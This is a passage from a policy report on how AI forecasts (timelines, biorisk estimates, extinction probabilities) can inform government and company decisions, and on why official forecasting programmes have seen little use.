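The third row could describe a testing unit that prevents only a quarter of the harm because companies can refuse to share their models. The table also shows why two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently, as Sarma and colleagues point out. If the chance of a security failure is 2%, an official who counts it as a loss of 1,000 should prepare, but an investor who would lose 25 should not.

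Lead time matters too. In the earlier example, a testing unit needs two years to open. For the advisers who thought a year's delay would add eight percentage points of risk, waiting a year has an expected loss of 8. It saves 10 if the year's news shows that the unit is unnecessary, so waiting is worthwhile only if such news is more than 80% likely. Advisers who also see a 50% chance of arrival by 2033 can't be that confident of such news. For the advisers who put the added risk at two points, the expected loss is only 2, so a 20% chance of such news is enough to justify waiting. If the unit could open within a week, ministers could wait for the ability to appear, and they would need good monitoring instead of a forecast.

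### How much weight to give short timelines

These calculations favour early preparation whenever preparing costs little and being unprepared would do serious harm. Sarma and colleagues call this the main argument for planning on short timelines. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised. If it arrived in 2050, governments that had begun preparing in the 2020s would have paid early for testing, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

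One argument against giving short timelines too much weight is that preparing for them costs more than it seems to. Staff who work on speculative threats can't work on present ones. Large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than start-ups, and limits on open models may concentrate power in a few firms. Badly drafted rules could block defensive uses of AI and discourage research, in amounts nobody can measure. If such effects raise the true cost of preparing from 10 to 40, against a loss of 100, the probability needed to justify preparing rises from 10% to 40%. Another objection is that the argument from asymmetric costs can justify preparing for almost any threat. Someone who puts the loss at 10,000 can defend spending 10 on a threat with a 0.2% chance of happening, and the same on every similar threat.

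Better timelines would not settle the dispute over acting early, because the two sides could agree on every date and still disagree about the drawbacks. Most of the hidden drawbacks come from restrictions on companies and researchers, and few come from hiring people to test models, so the case for acting early is much stronger for testing than for licensing or bans.

Very short timelines also weaken the case for slow preparations. If AGI arrives in 18 months, a unit that takes two years to set up will open too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommended measures would also come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company heads expect. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put quick measures first. A planner who thinks AGI will probably arrive soon might therefore negotiate access to companies' test results before designing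 a new institution.

### Policies that depend on the date

Some actions pay whenever AGI arrives. In the example below, the figures are net benefits, and AGI comes either in 2030 or in 2050.

| | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unit | +20 | +5 |
| Emergency licensing of AI developers | +60 | −20 |

The testing unit is worthwhile in both cases, while licensing is worthwhile only if the chance of the early date exceeds 25%. A government with the staff for both needs no forecast to decide on the unit. One with the staff for only one needs a forecast to choose between them, because licensing is the better choice if the chance of the early date is above about 38%. A robust action, meaning one that is worthwhile under every timeline, may therefore not be the best use of scarce staff.

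Sarma and colleagues count model testing, technical expertise, tracking AI abilities and international forums as robust choices for governments across different AI timelines. For AI companies, they add safety research to the list. The case for strict near-term safety rules depends on short timelines, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on longer ones. They want officials to state which assumption each policy relies on and to revisit it as evidence comes in.

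Even a wait-and-see approach requires early preparation. A government can wait to offer unemployment support until AI starts to displace workers, but legislators may need years to create the benefits, and agencies may need years to expand retraining. If officials do nothing until the job losses appear, they will not be able to provide the support when workers first need it.

### Indicators and triggers

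Sarma and colleagues suggest five things officials should watch to know when to revisit a policy: how well AI solves unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it does, its effects on productivity, the cost of training runs, and its performance on tasks that matter to national security. Each bears on a dispute among forecasters. For example, if companies spend ten times as much on training and abilities hardly improve, people who expect larger models alone to produce AGI should become less confident.

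They also say officials should reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI completes software projects that take several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first sign may be close, since the leading models' time horizons had reached about a working week by November 2026.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these. Officials find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, experts argue about its importance when AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

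Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first safety policy tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024 because it decided that the original level of ability did not justify the safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint led only to further testing and faster preparation.

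But the episode also shows why automatic rules are attractive. An organisation that can rewrite a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient is hardly bound by it, and officials can keep reassessing indefinitely. A government could make the reassessment automatic without fixing the response in advance. The law might require named officials to meet within 30 days of a given test result and publish their decision with reasons.

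### A worked case: AI and epidemics

An indicator is more useful if forecasters have said in advance what it would mean. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

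| Assumption | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

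Unlike the baseline, the last two rows show what a policy might achieve. In that scenario, the safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, they would save an expected 850 lives a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a different scenario, in which AI helps lone attackers, and estimates that the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase is also 0.85 points, but the paper equates it to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

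Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year. At the same value per life, preventing 850 deaths is worth about $7 billion, so the safeguards are worth their cost on either estimate if AI is sure to reach the level in the scenario. If AI has only a 10% chance of reaching it, and the safeguards achieve nothing otherwise, the expected benefit is $0.7 billion on the low estimate and $10 billion on the high one. The decision then depends more on how deadly the epidemic would be than on the AI forecast.

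The second row gives the risk in a world where AI passes the virology test, and in that world AI has probably improved at many other things too. A law that stopped models from answering virology questions would therefore not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%. An official who wants to know what a law would do has to ask forecasters about the law itself, as the study did with the safeguards.

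The virology condition soon came true. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. Taken literally, the study then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet the institute's next survey, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again found a median of 0.3% among 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But a government that had promised to multiply its biosecurity budget by five when AI passed the test would have acted on a much higher estimate than the next panel gave.

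The second survey accompanied a study that provided a better indicator. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could explain. Forecasters' median prediction for the AI group had been 27%. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

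They also estimated the risk for different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. A health ministry could calculate which of these results would justify a screening law before paying for the trial. The trial tests a practical skill that an attacker would need, so its results are more convincing evidence of danger than those of a written exam, but it doesn't measure many other factors, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic.

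### Company safety frameworks

AI companies keep developing new models after they test the current one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models can handle tasks about three times as long after half a year. A company that tests twice a year therefore has to estimate how capable its systems will become before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results, saying the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also decided to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after a model's main training. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes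 about six months.

The version in force since July 2026 sets no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. But if AI progress doubles in speed, six months will bring as much change as a year did before, so a fixed timetable will give less protection.

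The policy's threshold for automated research uses a forecast directly, because the company can meet it by expecting progress to double in speed as well as by observing it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The statements are compatible, and the forecast gave the company some lead time. However, the policy's firm requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports applies to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear how much an expectation alone obliges the company to do.

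The policy also depends on forecasts of competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in certain circumstances. One is that it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence will rarely exist when the leading American companies are within a few months of one another. Earlier versions promised adequate safeguards whatever other companies did. The research organisation GovAI argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but it also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

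Forecasts of when safeguards will be ready are as useful as forecasts of danger, because the risk depends on which comes first. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could find jailbreaks as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It reached that goal in October. However, nobody can score the company's forecasts of its own progress, because "moderate confidence" is not a probability.

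OpenAI has also made commitments that depend on forecasts. Under an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, if the company forecast that a model would reach a critical level of risk, it would "focus our efforts" on safety and continue development only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* notes that it is unclear what "focus our efforts" would commit the company to. A forecast can warn a company early, but the warning achieves little if nobody has decided how to respond.

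### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to stop relying on forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to companies or academics using such numbers. They start from the principle that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the release of open models, and that a probability without an explanation is not a reason. They then argue that none of the usual ways to justify a probability works for extinction.

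Forecasters can't rely on past cases to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because nothing like it has happened. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but forecasters can't use animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock has defended using base rates even for events that look unique, such as a country leaving the euro, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Forecasters can also split the path to extinction into steps, some of which have better precedents, but this helps least with the steps they care about most.

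Forecasters also lack a theory from which to calculate the risk from AI, whereas astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a partial substitute, which is to divide a harmful scenario into parameters, link each one to a measure of AI ability, and ask experts how the parameter's value would change as AI improves. Critics can then see where a number comes from and challenge a particular step. But the links still depend on experts' judgment, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few people know both AI development and the field at risk.

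Forecasters are left with only judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

The estimates can still inform some decisions despite the wide disagreement. If a measure is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, the estimates of at least three quarters of those AI experts and more than half of the superforecasters support it. If it is worth taking only at a risk above 15%, the estimates of less than a quarter of either group support it. The disagreement matters for measures with thresholds in between, which probably include most of the controversial ones.

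Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whom to trust, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate the chance of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that an organiser would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster gets the better score.

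These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in those questions affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Nearly all of those would concern events with probabilities above 1%, where the two agree, so they wouldn't help distinguish the forecasters. If the true probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0% and 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. About four of those events should happen, while the second forecaster's figures imply eight. An organiser who could find 800 independent questions could therefore detect a general habit of overestimating rare events, but she couldn't show that skill with rare floods or coups carries over to extinction. So this part of the argument depends on the lack of similar past cases, and adds less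 to that point than the figure of a trillion suggests.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The second effect can't be overwhelming, since superforecasters gave lower estimates than AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule rewards unsure forecasters for choosing the top of their range, because a forecast of zero brings an infinite penalty if the event happens. But that rule, like the Brier rule, gives the best expected score for an honest forecast. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right should forecast 0.55%, not 1%.

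Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using a single extinction probability to justify a costly restriction, but they do not show that the risk is small. A ministry that declines to prepare also acts on a belief about the risk. In the example with costs of 10 and 100, it must think the chance is below 10%, which would be just as hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that whoever wants to restrict people bears the burden of proof. That is persuasive against a ban on open models, but much less so against a budget to test them.

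Little of the argument applies to short-range forecasts of AI abilities. A forecaster who predicts next year's scores on hacking benchmarks can use past results as a base rate and extend a measured trend. She can explain her reasoning to the public, and the result arrives soon enough to score her forecast. The argument applies more to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, especially those based on comparisons with the brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far more tenuous than asteroid models. The epidemic forecasts fall in between. Researchers can test in a laboratory how much AI helps novices, but estimating an annual risk of 0.7% from those results still depends on judgment.

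### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts, and their reactions can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make governments complacent. Moore's law is the best-known case. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

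Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody acted on forecasts, and that each year by which the public forecast is earlier moves the real date forward by k years:

arrival = 2040 − k × (2040 − forecast)

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 without a forecast, and let k be the share of the gap between 2040 and the forecast date that the forecast closes. If k is 0.5, a forecast of 2030 leads investors to spend more, and AGI arrives in 2035, five years later than forecast and five years earlier than it otherwise would have. If k is 1, every forecast comes true, so a perfect record is no evidence that a forecaster understands AI. If governments respond to the forecast by restricting AI, k is negative, and a value of −0.5 would delay AGI until 2045. Nobody has measured k, and its sign may depend on whether investors or regulators take the forecast more seriously.

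Racing can make k larger. If a company expects a rival to build a powerful system soon, it has a reason to shorten its own safety testing, and the rival has the same reason. Anthropic gives a related argument for no longer promising to maintain safeguards regardless of what other developers do. It says that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An exaggerated forecast of one company's progress could therefore speed up several others.

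METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and AP (2026) reported the finding amid calls to slow AI development. Mowshowitz observed that the finding moved many people towards shorter timelines, and he raised the possibility of stopping the companies. Investors could see it as a reason to buy shares. It is too early to say which reaction will have the larger effect.

Regulation can make an accurate forecast look wrong. If forecasters estimate a 1.25% annual risk of an epidemic and governments respond with safeguards that reduce it to 0.4%, the original estimate will seem too high, even though it was right for a world without the safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI is not a fixed probability, because it depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

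Conditional forecasts deal with part of this problem, because the organiser scores only the forecast whose condition came true. An official who uses an unconditional forecast has to ask what response the forecaster assumed. If the forecaster put the chance of a disaster at 2% because she expected strict regulation, a minister who cites the 2% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood her.

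## Why governments and policy groups have made little use of forecasts

Unlike the ministry in the examples so far, governments have rarely received a probability and compared it with a threshold. Officials in the United States and Britain set up forecasting platforms and thousands of people entered forecasts, but the platforms closed with little public sign that they had changed any decisions.

### The official programmes

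In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned a market in geopolitical events but cancelled it before trading began, after an outcry over betting on national security. IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence services, later sponsored the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won and helped launch the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which staff with top-secret clearance traded contracts on world events for points instead of money.

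| Programme | Dates | Size | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA tournament | 2011 to 2015 | 2,246 volunteers in the winning project's first year | Research ended, and US intelligence reports did not take up the method |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market | 2010 to 2020 | 4,300 people, 190,000 forecasts | Funding expired |
| Cosmic Bazaar (UK) | From April 2020 | 2,000 people by February 2023 | Closed |
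| Foretell, later INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative | INFER's public site opened in 2022, and RAND took over in 2024 | 3,433 people, 200,901 forecasts | Closed |

The American market was more accurate than intelligence reports, so inaccuracy does not explain why it closed. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports with the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports used words instead of numbers, so experienced analysts had to estimate what probability each author had meant, and some of the reports' error may have come from these estimates. If an author wrote "likely" to mean 80% but the analysts took it as 60%, her Brier score for an event that happened would rise from 0.04 to 0.16. However, a minister who reads the report has to make the same guess and can misread the word in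 the same way.

The Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25% to 30%, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). Part of that lead came from how the project combined its forecasts, according to a wiki article, *Good Judgment Project*, so the result is overstated when people describe it, as they often do, as a victory of amateurs over professional analysts. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own market. The intelligence agencies might therefore have gained much of the improvement by combining their own analysts' forecasts differently.

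Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe how the American intelligence agencies' prediction market lost institutional support. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, agreed to run the market but then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods rather than operate finished ones, and the funding ran out in 2020. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total, or about once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts.

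Britain's Cosmic Bazaar looked more successful. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. They came from 41 departments and several allied countries, and competed to rank highly for accuracy. Ciocca and colleagues suggested it as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people took part. But high participation is not evidence that ministers used the forecasts. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was still looking for a company to supply a crowd forecasting platform. The government has since closed its internal platform, according to a former Treasury official who later joined the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation.

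The programme that dealt most with AI began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It became INFER at the University of Maryland, with AI among its first topics and plans for separate platforms for federal agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence services. In 2023 it announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters the same questions, some of them about AI (INFER, 2023). After moving to RAND it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which in May 2025 still aimed to be the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). It has since shut down. RAND has kept the questions and accuracy rankings in a public archive, which gives no reason for the closure.

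On average, the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed for their 2022 report gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period has not ended, but the question would be hard to settle even if it had, because it is unclear what counts as adoption. INFER already existed to inform American policymakers, so the event could be said to have happened almost at once, though a stricter definition might require a platform that officials had to consult.

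### Why American analysts ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, who knew the American programmes. They sorted the answers by obstacle, and many interviewees described more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
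| Little awareness of how accurate the platforms were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Some of the bureaucratic obstacles concerned careers. A crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as that of a manager who has spent twenty years on the subject, and scorekeeping creates a record of mistakes. Tetlock made a similar point about eminent experts at a conference in June 2026, saying that if they give numbers, "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). An expert who is already widely trusted gains little from a good score and may lose standing with a bad one. In addition, no office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports, and one analyst admitted having thought the platform was for people who "did not have an actual job".

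Lack of interest is harder to blame on the bureaucracy. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. That is true for a ministry that prepares once the chance reaches 10%, but not for one that waits until 30%. Another complained that the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their organisers chose questions that were easy to measure.

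These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Samotin and colleagues relied mainly on answers to a question about how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, so interviewees were suggesting remedies rather than explaining causes. Someone answering that question would more naturally say "find a senior sponsor" than "the forecasts weren't worth using." Most interviewees also had some connection with forecasting projects or the researchers' own work, and Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project.

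The figure for transparency is probably too low. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast, most people who answered wanted to know how the platform worked or who had taken part. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and that the platforms had not summarised that reasoning.

Nobody has yet tested whether forecasts were little used mainly because analysts resisted them or because they were irrelevant to the decisions being made. A senior official who required analysts to use crowd forecasts would improve decisions if resistance was the main problem, but would only add percentages to reports if the forecasts were irrelevant.

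### What happens to a probability in a ministry

The former Treasury official's account of British government suggests that a forecast can fail at several points before a minister decides. For example, the two groups of advisers from the start of this report, who put the chance of a dangerous AI ability by the end of 2028 at 10% and 2%, might send their estimates to different ministries.

A forecast may answer a question that officials haven't asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they first want help choosing the questions. A team worried about hospital computer systems may not recognise a forecast about "autonomous replication" as relevant, even though the same AI models might be able to attack those systems.

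If someone does see the connection, she may have fifteen minutes to read the material and two days to recommend something. She puts the figure in a submission, the short document that asks a minister to choose between options. Senior officials and the minister's private office then have to clear it, and according to the former official, they are likely to send a bare percentage back as too technical. She rewrites the sentence to say that the ability "could emerge before the end of 2028". Both ministries now have the same sentence, although one group of advisers thinks the risk is five times as high as the other does.

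Since 2015, American intelligence rules have tied the word "likely" to a range of 55% to 80%, which is more precise than the word alone but can still be too wide to guide a decision. A measure that costs 70 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of the loss is 80%, but not if it is 55%. Readers also may not know the official ranges. In interviews for *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), interpretations of "moderately likely" mostly ranged from 50% to 75%. The paper also recounts how, in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a 30% chance of success. The report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and he took it as encouragement.

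Even if the 10% figure survives clearance, a minister may not know what to do with it. The former official had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. A numerate minister would still need to know whether a testing unit would reduce the risk, what it would cost and whether Parliament would support it. She may reasonably move on to a submission that includes such information.

This is one person's account, and he had reasons to find fault with platforms and research, because funders preferred them when he was seeking money to train officials. It also conflicts with what Ciocca and colleagues heard in Washington, where most interviewees said they preferred percentages. People interested in forecasting may like numbers more than most officials do. Officials may also want percentages in principle but ignore them when they are busy.

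### Leicht's argument about AI policy groups

Campaigners and think tanks don't need a private office to approve their papers, and many of them know the forecasters personally, but Anton Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* that they have still made poor use of AI forecasts. He thinks the field has many people who predict AI progress and many who draft and promote policies, but almost nobody who works out what the predictions imply for political strategy.

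Leicht's evidence is a series of setbacks for advocates of AI safety after 2023. One is the veto of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have regulated models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Leicht thinks the bill was vetoed partly because such thresholds were becoming less precise. Part of the imprecision comes from growth in computing power. If training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at the level of the largest model will, two years later, cover models trained with as little as one twenty-fifth of the leading model's compute. A legislator who had seen that projection could have made the threshold rise over time.

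His other examples depend less on AI forecasts. He blames advocates for failing to foresee that AI's economic value would turn governments against safety measures, and that close ties to one party would lead the other to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have predicted the 2024 election. Leicht says advocates could have anticipated these changes from their own expectations about AI's political importance, but he cites no forecasts from 2023 that did so. These cases are better evidence that AI policy groups needed political forecasters than that they ignored technical ones.

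At least one group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did change course because it expected advanced AI to arrive before its research could succeed. In 2023, after two decades of work on the technical problem of controlling such AI, it turned to policy and public communication.

Leicht's explanation of why timing matters is more persuasive than his history. He argues that commercial and military interests usually block new AI rules, so advocates succeed mainly in short "policy windows" after an event such as the first visible wave of job losses or a major case of misuse. Politicians then turn to people who already have proposals, allies and credibility on that issue. An organisation can't acquire these in a few weeks, so it has to guess which window will open. He wants each organisation to bet on one course of events, even though a wrong guess might leave it nearly obsolete.

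An example shows when this would work. Suppose there are four organisations, and one of four equally likely events will open the next policy window. A generalist has a 10% chance of shaping policy whichever event occurs. A specialist has a 50% chance if the event it specialises in occurs, and no chance otherwise.

| Strategy | Chance that at least one organisation shapes policy |
|---|---|
| Four generalists | 34% |
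| Four specialists, one for each event | 50% |
| Four specialists, all for the same event | 23% |

The bets help only if organisations bet on different events, and people who read the same forecasts will tend to choose the same one. Leicht recognises this danger and hopes funders and some coordination will prevent it. His advice also suits campaigners better than governments. A think tank that prepared for job losses can close if a biological attack comes first, but a government has to respond to whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend measures that work under many timelines.

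### Documented uses

Some forecasting organisations have reached official readers. The British government cited Epoch AI's work in its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the Dutch government cited it in its strategy for generative AI. The European Commission cited it in a Q&A about the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's data may have influenced that threshold, but the citation can't show that it did, because the Q&A explains a law that legislators had already agreed. The data are also mostly measurements of past models, which a regulator can use to set a threshold today without forecasting anything.

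Governments have also occasionally paid for AI forecasts. Contracts Finder (2024), the British register of public contracts, lists a £66,201 contract for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks" that ran for less than three months. The listing does not show what the government did with the forecasts.

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that close to $100 million of philanthropic money had not demonstrably improved decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior American national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. Most of the details are confidential,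 so outsiders can't check whether the advice changed anything.

He could describe one case publicly. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, expected most existing AI benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited researchers to propose better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. The institute says it was told that the forecasts influenced this decision. The link is plausible, but a research funder that already likes forecasting is much easier to persuade than a ministry.

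Forecasts that influence decisions can also make them worse. In the institute's epidemic study, the typical forecast of when AI would match expert virologists was at least five years too late, and a company that had timed its safeguards by it would have been just as late. To judge whether forecasts help, an evaluator would need to know what officials planned before they saw a forecast, what they did afterwards and how it turned out. A ministry could easily collect the first two by asking officials to write down their preferred option before they open the forecast.

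### Remedies

Several organisations have tried to bring forecasters closer to the people they advise. A think tank report, CNAS (2017), recommended that small strategy teams inside government offices make predictions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative later hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with RAND analysts, according to RAND (2024). Analysts there also used crowd forecasts in research on Chinese chipmaking tools and planned to compare them with their own. A forecaster who works alongside analysts can discover that a question is useless before hundreds of people answer it. But the six forecasters worked with researchers rather than ministers, and the programme closed before it was clear whether the arrangement affected policy.

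Written reasons would answer the complaint that a bare number is impossible to interpret, and would help officials find out why they disagree. If one adviser says 20% and another 60%, their reasons may show that they disagree about a single fact that someone can look up. However, forecasters for the RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors already wrote 183,752 reasons, about 450 for each published question, which is more than any minister could read. Someone has to reduce the reasons for each question to a paragraph on what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong.

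Letting decision-makers choose the questions is probably more important. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the June 2026 conference that researchers should start with what policymakers want to know rather than the academic literature. Ciocca and colleagues propose a platform where policymakers would submit questions and editors would make them clear and answerable. This would reduce the risk of giving precise answers to questions policymakers didn't ask, but officials who don't know which risks matter will need to talk them through with someone before submitting a question.

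Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, goes further and would have forecasters estimate how likely each policy option is to succeed. He doubts that officials will change their minds because of forecasts that outsiders simply make available. His method is to split a policy into the steps it needs and forecast each one. Applied to the AI testing unit, it might look like this:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
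|---|---|
| Parliament gives the unit a right of access to models | 70% |
| Companies hand over their models in time | 80% |
| The testers find the dangerous ability | 60% |
| Ministers act on the finding | 50% |

The chance that all four succeed is 17%. If better testing methods raised the third figure to 70%, the overall chance would rise to 20%. If ministers agreed in advance how to respond, and so raised the last figure to 80%, it would reach 27%. A minister can use these estimates to decide what to do next, which is not possible with a forecast date for AGI. The method takes time, though, and Spokojny expects decision-makers to resent forecasters who give a probability that their policy will fail. He also notes that researchers have not rigorously studied how well such conditional forecasts work.

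In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn forecasts into policy advice, a task that would otherwise fall to officials. Entrants received five forecasts about the following 18 to 24 months, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, jobs in finance and a possible crash in AI shares. Each entrant chose one and wrote a short submission to a named political leader, with options and a recommendation, in roughly the format that British ministers receive. The centre published 29 submissions, and judges with government and policy experience graded them. It planned to help the best authors get their advice to the relevant decision-makers.

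A minister can act on such a document much more easily than on a percentage, and an official can adapt it within her two days. But the organisers, not ministers, chose the five subjects, so the competition did little to solve the problem of unasked questions. The judges could assess whether a submission was well written but not whether a government would follow it. Advice drafted by outsiders also reflects their own priorities, which is why lobbyists readily offer it. The competition will have shown that the format works if an official uses a submission and can say which option she would have chosen without it.

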